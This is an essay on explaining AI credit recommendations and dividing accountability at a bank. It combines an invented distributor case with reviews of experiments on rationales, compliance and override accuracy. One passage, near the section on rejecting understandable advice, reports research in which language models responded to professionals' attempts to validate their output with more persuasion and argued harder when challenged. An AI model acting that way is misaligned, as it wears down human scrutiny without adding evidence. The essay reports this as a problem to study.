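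The bank's model does not easily meet these conditions, because nobody can check a 14% risk estimate just by looking at the company. The bank could give the model a smaller role. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims with high enough scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. An employee can therefore explain any rejection. At the bank, a high estimate could trigger a review without deciding the outcome. If the sales ledger then showed that the main buyer was two months behind on its payments, the bank could defend a cut on that basis alone. But if the officers found nothing, they would leave the line unchanged, and the bank would lose the benefit of any pattern that only the model could detect.

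### A decision record for the invented case

In the record below, the chief credit officer delays the cut. The comparison with past borrowers is new, and all the figures are invented.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | The chief credit officer will keep the line at $20 million for three months, then cut it to $8 million unless new evidence changes the decision. This overrides the model's recommendation to cut now. |
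| Why 14% and not 2% | The officers relied on 12 years of punctual payments and judged the distributor's weak points separately. The model gives a high risk only when two of them occur together: dependence on one buyer and heavy month-end drawing. |
| Tests of these factors | With normal drawing, the model's estimate falls to 5%. With less dependence on one buyer, it falls to 6%. Changing the outlook for the sector has no effect. |
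| Why the pattern may hold here | The main buyer may be paying late. The bank has not confirmed this. Among past borrowers with both weak points, 8 of the 60 whose lines the bank left alone defaulted within a year (13%), as did 6 of the 40 whose lines it cut (15%). The bank's own cuts therefore probably did not create the pattern. |
| Record on similar cases | The bank traced 60 of 200 past disagreements to faults in the model. A clean data check lowers the chance of a fault here to about 9%, which gives a blended default risk of about 13%. |
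| What the officers knew | They named no fact that the model lacked. It already uses payment history. |
| Why wait | Cutting pays at a risk above 7.5%, or 11.7% if the distributor would move its other business. Waiting has an expected cost of about $65,000 at most. It gives the bank time to see the sales ledger and the distributor time to find other funding. |
| What would change the decision | The bank will keep the full line if the buyer is paying on time, month-end drawing is back to normal, and the distributor isn't achieving this by paying its suppliers late. It will cut at once if the distributor misses a payment or loses the buyer. |
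| Limits | The model can't show how a cut would affect the distributor. The 60 borrowers are a small group, consistent with a true default rate of anywhere from 7% to 24%, and the model learned from them, so they don't confirm its estimate independently. |

The committee can dispute specific points in this explanation, for example by arguing that the distributor's other business is safe or that three months is too long. The officer should also tell the committee now that there is about a 3% chance of a default during the wait, and that the bank would then lose roughly $4.8 million more than if it had already recovered the $12 million. If a default happened, the committee could compare the loss with the risk it had knowingly accepted.

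A weaker record of a decision to cut immediately might read:

> The bank's AI model, which is 97% accurate, has identified the distributor as high risk because of the downturn in food distribution and other factors. Credit officers have carefully reviewed the recommendation. In line with policy, the bank will reduce the credit line to $8 million.

This is easier to read, but the committee couldn't tell from it whether the decision was right. The accuracy figure is nearly meaningless, because only about 3% of the bank's borrowers default in a year and a model that predicted no defaults would also be 97% accurate. The figure also doesn't show how reliable the model is when it disagrees with the officers, and the bank had traced 30% of those disagreements to faults in the model.

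The stated reason is false, since changing the sector outlook left the estimate at 14%. Nobody can test "other factors". The claim of a careful review leaves out that the officers put the risk at 2%. Without the two estimates and the break-even risk, the committee can't work out whether the cut makes financial sense. It also can't tell who made the choice, whether anyone considered waiting, or what would lead the bank to reconsider.

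### Versions for the board, the supervisor and the customer

The same record won't suit every reader. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank told the MIT Sloan Management Review panel that firms should specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose. The board's risk committee has to decide whether the officer made a reasonable choice with the bank's money, so its version should start with the two estimates, the break-even risk and the cost of waiting, and report the officers' disagreement prominently. The tests can go in an appendix.

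A supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, will probably care less about this one distributor than about whether the bank controls its model. The supervisor needs the development records that Selbst and Barocas describe, the error rates of the data check, a list of past faults and what the bank did about them, and a log of overrides. The law may also dictate some of what the explanation must contain.

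The distributor needs reasons that it can act on or dispute. Kolářová and Schmude offer a sample based on an Austrian employment agency's plan to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sets out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm someone, instead of simply assuring people that the system is safe. The bank could likewise acknowledge the case against its own view:

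> We plan to reduce your credit line from $20 million to $8 million in three months. You have paid us on time for 12 years, and we took that into account. However, you depend on one buyer for most of your sales and draw heavily on the line at the end of each month. Among our past borrowers, that combination has often led to default. We do not know whether it will in your case. Please send us your current sales ledger and a record of your payments to suppliers. We will keep the full line if your buyer is paying on time, your month-end drawing has returned to normal, and you are not delaying payments to suppliers. You can also ask the chief credit officer to review the decision or correct any of these facts.

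The distributor's version omits the model's estimate and the bank's profit calculation, which the distributor doesn't need in order to respond. It must still give the same reasons as the committee's version, or the distributor might spend the three months working on the wrong problem.

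## How explanations change what decision-makers do

An explanation of the distributor's 14% risk figure should make the credit officers more likely to accept the figure if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Experiments, however, have mostly found that explanations often change how readily people follow a system's advice but seldom make them better at telling good advice from bad.

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people depart from. An explanation may lower this rate by removing mistaken doubts or sensible ones, and the rate alone can't show which. It helps to also measure override accuracy, the share of overrides that prove correct.

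### Screening ideas with and without written reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested the kind of written rationale that a bank's language model might produce. The researchers ran it with MIT Solve, which holds annual challenges for projects with a social purpose. The 228 participants, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real entries to a global health challenge and decided whether each was good enough for the next round.

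GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, recommended passing or failing each entry. Participants worked without AI, with only the recommendation, or with the recommendation and a rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of these conditions and chose the entries at random, so they could attribute differences in the decisions to the type of help.

Lane and colleagues have since revised their conclusions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) analyses 3,002 decisions from the experiment. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on the latest version, which is less favourable to the rationales.

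| Version | What people did | Decision quality | Good ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Rejected 9 percentage points more entries with AI help; followed advice based on subjective criteria 12 points more often with a rationale | Not a main finding | Not a main finding |
| 2025 | Agreed with the AI more often when they had its help, especially on rejections | Better with either kind of AI help; the rationale added nothing | The rationale may have increased them |
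| 2026 | Complied more with a rationale, especially when it advised rejection | Better with the bare recommendation only | The rationale increased them substantially |

All three versions describe the same experiment, so the later ones are not independent confirmation. The conclusion that the rationale did not improve decisions has held up. It is less certain whether the rationale cancelled the benefit of the recommendation, because the 2025 and 2026 versions differ on this point.

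Reports also differ on how much agreement increased. The 2025 conference paper says people with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with it, while the working-paper abstract reprinted by Ethical Psychology (2025) says 19 percentage points. The second figure fits better with the technology firm Okoone's article on the latest version, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which puts agreement at 54% without AI and roughly 75% with either kind of help.

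If those rounded figures are right, the rationale barely changed how often people agreed with the AI overall, but it changed which recommendations they followed. According to Okoone, people who were given a rationale advanced fewer poor ideas but also rejected more good ones.

Lane and colleagues attribute the harm to people reading the rationale instead of checking the entry, so that they caught and overrode fewer of the model's mistakes. The 2024 version contains an apparent exception. When the model recommended rejection on objective, measurable criteria, people who clicked more on the recommendation overrode it more often, particularly if it came with a rationale. But the researchers did not assign people to click more, so those who did may already have been more suspicious.

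Advice to reject may be especially persuasive because people tend to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejection also avoids committing money and is easy to defend. The bank's recommendation to cut a credit line is negative too, so a fluent rationale might push the officers towards the cut. The effect could be weaker at the bank, since cutting the credit line disrupts a 12-year relationship, whereas rejecting an entry to a challenge leaves things as they are.

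One weakness of the benchmark is that its latest version counts a decision as correct if it matches the judgment of four experts, although nobody knows how the rejected ideas would have turned out. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points out that screening failures are invisible for this reason. It also cites evidence that people associate novelty with impracticality even when they say they value creativity. If the four experts shared that tendency, the experiment may have counted some rejections of good ideas as correct.

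The participants were also screening many entries quickly. A chief credit officer with three months and a sales ledger has more opportunity to check a recommendation. Lane and colleagues want to test whether rationales work differently at later stages of a decision.

### Plain reasons can increase reliance too

A bank might try to avoid the problem by asking for neutral language. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each made 20 decisions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and all but one group also read an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

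Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. Reliance did differ significantly, with people following the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive style had a smaller one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. An explanation may therefore still influence people after its sales language is removed.

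Following the model more often didn't raise accuracy, even though the model was right on roughly 67% to 76% of the cases in the pool. This was apparently because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The finding about reliance came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. People also learned after each decision whether they had been right, whereas the bank's officers would wait up to a year for that feedback and, for some decisions, would never get it.

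About 30% of people who saw the AI's prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 22.5% of those given somewhat persuasive explanations and 23.8% of those given extremely persuasive ones. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give no reason to prefer persuasive explanations.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026), a study of hospital staff rosters, participants generally welcomed explanations of the AI's recommendations, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the advice or how confident they were. Eye tracking suggested that people spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge, which may be why the explanations did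 not help. The equivalent at the bank would be an officer who spends more time on the rationale and less on the sales ledger.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports on experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, in which people caught 16.2% of an AI system's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The first version of the researchers' paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". Their August 2026 revision kept both figures but reported that the differences in error recovery between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the result needs to be interpreted with care. The researchers now conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

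Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found no benefit from written explanations either, but they tested language models, not people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made 2,730 judgments about forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, they judged how large a forecast's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data, feature attributions and performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation of the same material. The difference was not significant.

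In another task, the explanations seemed to make the judges worse at flagging forecasts based on inputs unlike the training data. This matters to a bank that plans to have one language model review another's rationales, because a well-written rationale could hide the unfamiliar cases that the reviewer should catch. The result is not evidence about credit officers, however.

### When people reject advice they can understand

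Explanations can also lower compliance. DeStefano and colleagues studied a fashion company whose employees used algorithmic recommendations to decide how much stock to send to its shops. Employees rejected a readable model's advice more often than an opaque model's, because they overrated their understanding of the readable one and thought they could tell when it was wrong.

The same mistake is possible in the distributor's case. The model gives a high estimate only when dependence on one buyer is combined with heavy month-end drawing. An officer who learns that dependence on one buyer adds risk may recall a distributor that did well with only one buyer, conclude that the model has overreacted, and so correct for a rule that the model doesn't use.

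People may also resist a recommendation because its explanation reveals something they object to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants more often overrode the recommendation that would have made the most profit. Those overrides were errors if judged by profit, but they may have been the fairest decisions in the experiment. A firm therefore has to decide what counts as a correct decision before it can measure override accuracy.

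Overriding an AI system may be uncomfortable even when nobody objects. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on a 440-person experiment in which people became less confident in their judgment after AI advice contradicted it. Confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. An officer who keeps the full credit line may therefore be less confident than one who accepts the recommended cut, regardless of who has better evidence, so confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need a second look.

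Asking a language model to defend its answer may make matters worse. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model responded with more attempts to persuade them. MIT Sloan Management Review also reported in February 2026 on models that argue harder when challenged. At the bank, a second or third round of questions might produce a longer case for the cut without any new facts about the distributor.

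Professional knowledge offers some protection against AI errors, but how much depends on the task. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and people without medical training assessed images of skin with AI help. Those without training deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while the physicians were more likely to catch its errors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

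In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, the AI influenced experts and others to a similar degree. One possible reason is that the experts were people connected with the organisation, such as employees, sponsors and reviewers, and not necessarily specialists in the health problem an entry addressed. Another may be that a physician can check the AI's answer against a visible feature of the skin, whereas nobody can tell whether a proposal will work by looking at it. A credit officer's problem is somewhere between the two, because the sales ledger can confirm late payments but cannot show whether they will lead to default.

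### Explanations that make checking easier

Helena Vasconcelos, a researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, argues that people engage more with an explanation when it is simpler than the task itself. The article describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI system's summary of a passage by reading the passage or by studying the summary and an explanation of it. Both were equally hard, so people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either.

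Balakrishnan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that explanations can help in a business task. Error fell by 25% when they told people which inputs the demand-forecasting algorithm used. This helped people judge whether they had information that the algorithm didn't use. The explanation was also short and gave no reasons to accept the algorithm's forecast.

Chan also found a benefit in another experiment, where explanations complemented the information people already had and improved their accuracy. Participants nevertheless undervalued these explanations because they failed to think through how they would use them in different circumstances. Asking officers whether they want more explanation is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether it would help them.

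Marusich and colleagues also suggest that results may depend on the task, citing a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions. In another study they cite, turning feature attributions into stories tended to greatly improve people's understanding of a model without affecting whether they agreed with it. Because people can understand a recommendation better without judging it better, a firm has to test for both.

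These findings suggest that an explanation is most useful when it points people to a fact they can check or identifies information the system doesn't use. For the distributor, a one-line note that the model uses payment history but not the owner's guarantees would do the latter. A paragraph about the dangers of relying on one buyer would do neither, even if it were accurate.

### Why higher compliance can mean worse decisions

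A bank can see the difference between compliance and judgment in an invented set of 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Overriding a wrong recommendation produces a right decision, and overriding a right one produces a wrong decision. The number of right final decisions is therefore:

right final decisions = right recommendations + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. Officers who see the recommendations without a rationale override 20, 14 of them correctly, and end with 80 + 14 − 6 = 88 correct decisions. With a written rationale, they override only eight, five of them correctly, and end with 80 + 5 − 3 = 82. Compliance rises from 80% to 92%, while accuracy falls from 88% to 82%.

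The table adds two other invented outcomes. In one, the officers overestimate how well they understand a readable model. In the other, they receive evidence they can check quickly.

| What the officers see | Overrides | Correct overrides | Compliance | Override accuracy | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 20 | 14 | 80% | 70% | 88 |
| Written rationale | 8 | 5 | 92% | 63% | 82 |
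| Readable rule they overrate their grasp of | 30 | 14 | 70% | 47% | 78 |
| Evidence they can check | 16 | 15 | 84% | 94% | 94 |

Compliance is higher when the recommendation comes with either the rationale or the checkable evidence than when it comes alone, but the rationale makes decisions worse and the evidence makes them better. The overconfident officers comply least and do worst. They would have done better by following every recommendation, which is true whenever fewer than half of the overrides are correct.

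The rationale leads to fewer right decisions mainly because officers override the model less often. If their eight overrides had still been 70% accurate, they would have made about 83 right decisions, only one more than they did. Override accuracy alone can therefore be misleading. An officer who overrode the model only once, correctly, would have perfect override accuracy but just 81 right decisions. The bank should also count how many of the 20 wrong recommendations the officers caught. They caught 14 with the bare recommendation and five with the rationale.

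Counting right decisions treats all mistakes as equally costly, which is rarely true in lending. Suppose the recommendations are to approve or refuse a loan. With bare recommendations, officers make 12 wrong decisions, refusing six good loans and approving six bad ones. With a rationale, they make 18, refusing 15 good loans and approving three bad ones. The officers make more mistakes with the rationale, but those mistakes cost the bank less in total if approving a bad loan costs more than three times as much as refusing a good one.

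It easily could be, because a default on the distributor's $12 million would cost the bank about 13 times the margin it earns on that sum in a year. Lane and colleagues suggest that rationales could be useful where a firm wants people to be cautious, as in fraud detection or compliance screening. But a bank that wants more caution can lower the level of risk at which it refuses a loan. It can record that change, test it and defend it to the risk committee, whereas the extra caution a persuasive rationale produces may vary with the wording.

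### Preserving an independent check

The simplest safeguard is to have officers record their own estimate and reasons before they see the model's. Okoone recommends a first assessment of this kind. At the bank, the officers would file their 2% estimate with the evidence for it, and would have to give a reason for any later move towards 14%. The record would also show whether they had found a new fact or merely read a good argument. Officers who have committed themselves in writing may defend their first view, particularly since professionals already tend to favour advice that agrees with them. The bank could reduce this risk by also asking them to write down what would change their minds.

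The officers should then see evidence they can check, which for the distributor means the model's inputs, the results of changing them and the sales ledger. The written rationale should come last, and the officers may not need it. If the bank uses one, it could ask for the best case for keeping the line as well as for cutting it. Lane and colleagues propose testing such two-sided rationales, along with interfaces that encourage disagreement, but neither is an established remedy.

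An explanation should state the prediction's uncertainty near the top. In earlier work, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they had information about a prediction's uncertainty than when they had the prediction alone. The explanation could show the officers the margin of error around the default rate among similar past borrowers, and the chance that the model has a fault even after a clean data check. These figures would help them judge how much to rely on the 14%, which a confident paragraph about the food industry would not.

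To find out whether any of this works, the bank has to know which recommendations were wrong. The 200 past disagreements are a better test than live cases, because the bank has already investigated them, while the answers in live cases come late or never. The bank could give these cases, without the findings, to officers who had not worked on them, and randomly vary whether the officers see the recommendation alone, with a rationale or with checkable evidence.

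A difference between 88% and 82% could easily arise by chance in two groups of 100 decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 550 independent decisions in each group. Three officers in each group could supply 600 decisions by each reviewing all 200 cases, although three decisions on one case provide less information than decisions on three different cases. A smaller bank could use the same test to find large effects, such as a rationale that stops officers from catching most of the faults, but it couldn't rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

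## Dividing accountability inside the firm

Checking a recommendation helps only if someone has the authority to act on the result. In the hypothetical case, the chief credit officer has that authority, but other people built the model, chose its data and wrote the rule that sets the credit limit. If the decision goes badly, the bank will need to know who is accountable for each part of it, and it can settle that more fairly before a loss occurs.

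### Why responsibility blurs

The problem of many hands gets worse when software does part of the work. *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* gives the example of an applicant rejected by an AI-assisted recruitment system. The recruiter says the recommendation came from the software, the software company points to the statistical model, the engineers say they only designed the architecture, and the managers say they followed procedure. An auditor can reconstruct the decision, but nobody can fully explain it or take responsibility for it.

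In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. Where many hands are involved, the people concerned may together have had enough control to prevent the harm. Matthias argued that with machines that learn, there may be no such people. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises his reasoning. Holding someone responsible requires that they had some control over what happened and could have known about it. If a machine keeps learning, its makers and operators have limited ability to control or predict its behaviour, so none of them is a suitable person to hold responsible.

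People may still find someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the human's expense. In *The blame game*, Schneider (2023) recalls the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018 while its software was in control and a human driver sat behind the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber, which ran the test. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. At the bank, the nearest human might be the account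 manager who has to tell the distributor about the cut.

### Real gaps and gaps that firms create

Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that keep changing during use, whereas the bank's model stays the same until staff retrain it. If the model has misjudged this distributor, nobody at the bank could have foreseen that particular error, but staff knew from the 200 past disagreements that model faults cause about 30% of such disputes. They could therefore foresee errors of this kind and decide who should look for them. This fits the view, held by some scholars whom Lima and colleagues cite, that even complex algorithms are tools whose behaviour reflects the decisions of their designers and users.

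Champagne and Tonkens, writing about automated warfare, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for what a machine does. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly pledged to take responsibility for accidents. This guarantees that someone will answer for the outcome, but a volunteer who can't inspect or stop the system takes the blame for something they can't control. A few theorists would hold the AI itself responsible in some limited sense. Critics reply that punishing something that can't suffer is meaningless. Holding the AI responsible would also leave the firm's risk committee with nobody to question.

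How a firm describes an AI system can widen the gap. Researchers led by the Boston Consulting Group's Matthew Kropp gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same document, which contained several errors. The researchers attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee" (Fortune, 2026). Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report that calling the AI an employee reduced the number of errors people found by 18%. It also lowered individual accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the accountability assigned to the AI by 8. Participants in that group were also more likely to ask a colleague to review the work, which adds a reviewer without making anyone accountable.

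The document was the same in every group, so the technology can't explain the difference. For a credit model that staff can test and switch off, most of the apparent gap looks avoidable. The rest arises when everyone works carefully and the model is still wrong. In that case there may be nobody to blame, but someone can still owe the committee an explanation.

### What explanations do to responsibility

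Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of a model's output can make responsibility less clear, even though a firm might hope they would clarify it. They rely on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats blame as a response to the reasons on which someone acted. If a system appears to give reasons for its decisions, people may see it as blameworthy and overlook the developers.

Explanations may also shift blame to the people a decision affects by giving them a false impression of control. If the bank tells the distributor that normal month-end drawing would save its credit line, outsiders may blame the distributor for failing to comply, even if late payments from its main buyer leave it no choice. Lima and colleagues add that developers, who control what the explanations contain, could exploit both effects to escape responsibility. They call for interpretable models and binding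 regulation.

This is mainly a philosophical argument, and much of the evidence behind it concerns how people blame AI in general. Schneider, in a master's thesis, found no significant difference in blame between explainable and opaque AI after a joint decision with a manager. In both cases, people tended to blame the manager more than the AI. This is only one thesis, but it doesn't support the idea that an explanation leads observers to blame the manager less.

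Observers assign some responsibility to advisers, whether human or AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers held an AI adviser nearly as responsible as a human one when someone followed its selfish advice, with average responsibility scores of 35.7 for the AI and 37.8 for the human. They did not punish the decision-maker any less for following the human than for following the AI.

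People who use a system may also feel less responsible themselves. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half also saw SHAP feature attributions. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

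The main measure was how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. With other attitudes held constant, those who found the AI more transparent did this less. But they also trusted its competence more and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome, and people with either attitude accepted more wrong advice. In the researchers' statistical model, the effects of perceived transparency add up as follows:

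wrong advice accepted: −0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = +0.173

People who found the AI transparent accepted more of both its correct and its incorrect advice, by about the same amount. Over 12 tasks, participants switched from right to wrong about once on average and from wrong to right only 0.6 times, so consulting this deliberately inaccurate AI lowered their accuracy overall.

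The study is weaker evidence about explanations than these figures suggest. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, but not how transparent the AI seemed or how responsible people thought it was. Receiving an explanation correlated only weakly with assigning responsibility to the AI (0.10) and with accepting wrong advice (0.105), and among 200 people, correlations that small could easily arise by chance. Participants also answered the responsibility questions after the tasks, so some may have followed the AI first and held it responsible afterwards. The experiment shows a plausible way for explanations to weaken scrutiny, but not that they do so in a bank, where the stakes are much higher.

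Some people prefer not to have an explanation because it might oblige them to act. The loan officers in Chan's study could see an AI's predictions about two borrowers and then choose whether to look at the reasons. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that the study had 2,512 participants and that the AI put one borrower's default risk below 10% and the other's above 90%. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1 if the loan was repaid.

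In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants looked at the risk scores, but only about 45% looked at the explanations. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. They apparently didn't want to learn that their profitable choice might be discriminatory, since this gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. If they had only wanted to avoid extra reading, the gap would have remained.

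Observers who could penalize participants for accepting biased recommendations set penalties 51% higher for those who had chosen not to know. The bank should therefore put the tested explanation in every file instead of leaving officers to request it. A chief credit officer whose bonus depends only on loan losses might similarly prefer not to learn that the bank's own cuts had caused some of the defaults in the training data.

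### Staff who defend decisions they did not make

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes what happens when a firm requires people to justify decisions they have no power to change. Part of the research took place at a large German bank, where Mayer interviewed 55 loan consultants and 15 customers. In 2017 the bank's managers handed loan decisions to an AI system. Consultants entered the customer's data and clicked a button. If the system rejected the application, it produced a page of bullet points for the consultant to use in explaining why.

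The system's reasons often puzzled the consultants. One could not see why it had cited an "unstable financial situation" when refusing someone with an above-average income and no debts. Consultants hid the page and gave their own reasons, such as a new income threshold due to inflation, so that they would still look like experts. One told a customer that he must have a bad entry in his credit history, and insisted on this even after the customer said he had no outstanding debts.

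*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), which draws on the same field research, reports that several customers noticed the officers' uncertainty and that some moved to a competitor. The consultants deserve criticism for inventing reasons, but their managers had made them answer for decisions they could neither understand nor override, and they got little feedback from customers, who rarely came back.

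A biotechnology company in the study did better. Its seed sorters also lost the power to decide which seeds to keep, and at first they made up reasons too, usually citing the seeds' colour. But the supply chain managers who relied on them kept asking for more detail, so the sorters studied the machine's images, compared its patterns with how the seeds grew, and began meeting weekly with the managers. They came to understand the output well enough to use it when answering customers' complaints.

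The sorters still couldn't overturn a decision, so information, time and repeated questions evidently helped even without that power. People can pass on an output without being able to answer for it. Recruiters at a consumer goods company openly showed managers their AI system's scores and graphs, but one admitted to having "no clue" why it had chosen particular traits. The distributor's account manager is in a better position than the German consultants, because a customer of 12 years will come back with questions. The bank should give the account manager the true reasons and access to someone who can change the decision.

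### Judging people by their process or their results

The committee can judge the chief credit officer by how the officer reached the decision (process accountability) or by what happened afterwards (outcome accountability). Most firms mix the two. There is little evidence on which type makes people use automated advice better, and it does not clearly favour either.

*Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a RAND commentary, reports that automation bias fell when researchers held participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports judging people at least partly by results. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, though they may have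 been more careful to begin with.

Reminding people of their responsibility seems to do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that emphasising users' responsibility for the final hiring decision did not help, but giving them ratings on several factors instead of only an overall score did. Matschak and colleagues suggest displaying a reminder such as "Final decision authority remains with you," but they also propose making users justify a change of mind, which at least requires them to do something.

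Accountability may also make people too reluctant to use a good system. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people penalise algorithms more than humans for errors. They reason that people who expect more scrutiny may dwell on an algorithm's imperfections, even if it is usually right. The effect could also depend on the kind of accountability. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered an experiment to separate the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the output.

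The main argument for process accountability on a single loan is that the outcome depends partly on chance. A wrong answer in a simulation usually shows that someone made a mistake, but a good lending decision can end in default, and a careless one usually won't. Chan's results also suggest caution about rewarding outcomes, since the people who earned more from repayment were the ones who avoided explanations. But under process accountability, officers may learn to write impressive files without thinking any harder. The bank can guard against this by checking whether the evidence in the file is true and by comparing results over many decisions, where chance matters less.

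### Matching each duty to information, time and authority

A bank can assign the roles in four steps:

1. List every choice that affects the result, including those in the model's design and in how staff use its output.
2. Put one name against each choice. A committee can review a choice, but a named person should explain it.
3. Ask whether that person has the information, time and authority to do the job. If not, supply what is missing or move the duty to someone who has it.
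4. Try the arrangement on an old case. Ask the decision owner to reject a recommendation and see whether the credit line actually stays open.

In the invented case, the list shows that nobody has taken responsibility for the rule that turns 14% into an $8 million limit. The developers regard the rule as credit policy, while the officers think it is part of the model. The bank assigns it to the chief credit officer, who already decides whether to apply it. The other duties are as follows.

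| Role | Answers for | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, definition of default, known weaknesses | Records of the bank's past cuts as well as of defaults | Hours set aside to investigate faults that officers report | Correct the model or withdraw it |
| Validator | Whether the tests would reveal a serious fault | The model, its data and the 200 past disagreements | A full review before launch and after each retraining | Block the model or restrict its use |
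| Decision owner: chief credit officer | Whether to follow this recommendation | Both estimates, the tested explanation and the sales ledger | A day for the first checks, and longer if waiting is cheap | Accept, reject, delay or change the cut |
| Approver: chief risk officer | Whether the reasons justify an exception this large | The decision record, including any dissent | A day before the decision takes effect | Refuse it or send it back |
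| Board, through its risk committee | How much risk the bank takes, and whether the other four can do their jobs | Fault and override rates, staffing, the records of the largest cases | A regular place on the agenda | Change limits, budgets and managers, or stop using the model |

The validator must not report to the developer, because bank guidance expects "effective challenge" from people with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The approver should not repeat the owner's whole analysis, because if both sign the same form after the same briefing, each may assume the other has checked it. The chief risk officer therefore checks only whether the recorded reasons support leaving $12 million more at risk than the model advises.

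When a firm assigns responsibility for reviews, the time they take is the easiest thing to overlook. Suppose a proper review of a disagreement takes six hours and the credit officers have 240 hours a month for reviews, enough for 40 disagreements. If a retrained model produces 80, the bank can hire more people, send only the largest cases to the officers, or leave the other credit lines unchanged until someone has reviewed them. If it asks the same officers to sign off all 80, it cuts each review to three hours without anyone having decided that three hours is enough.

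The bank also needs to protect reasoned overrides. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy) describes a worry among ethicists that officials will rely too much on algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from them. A credit officer could easily have the same fear, since colleagues will share the blame if the officer follows the model and loses money, but an officer who overrides it and loses money may have to face the committee alone.

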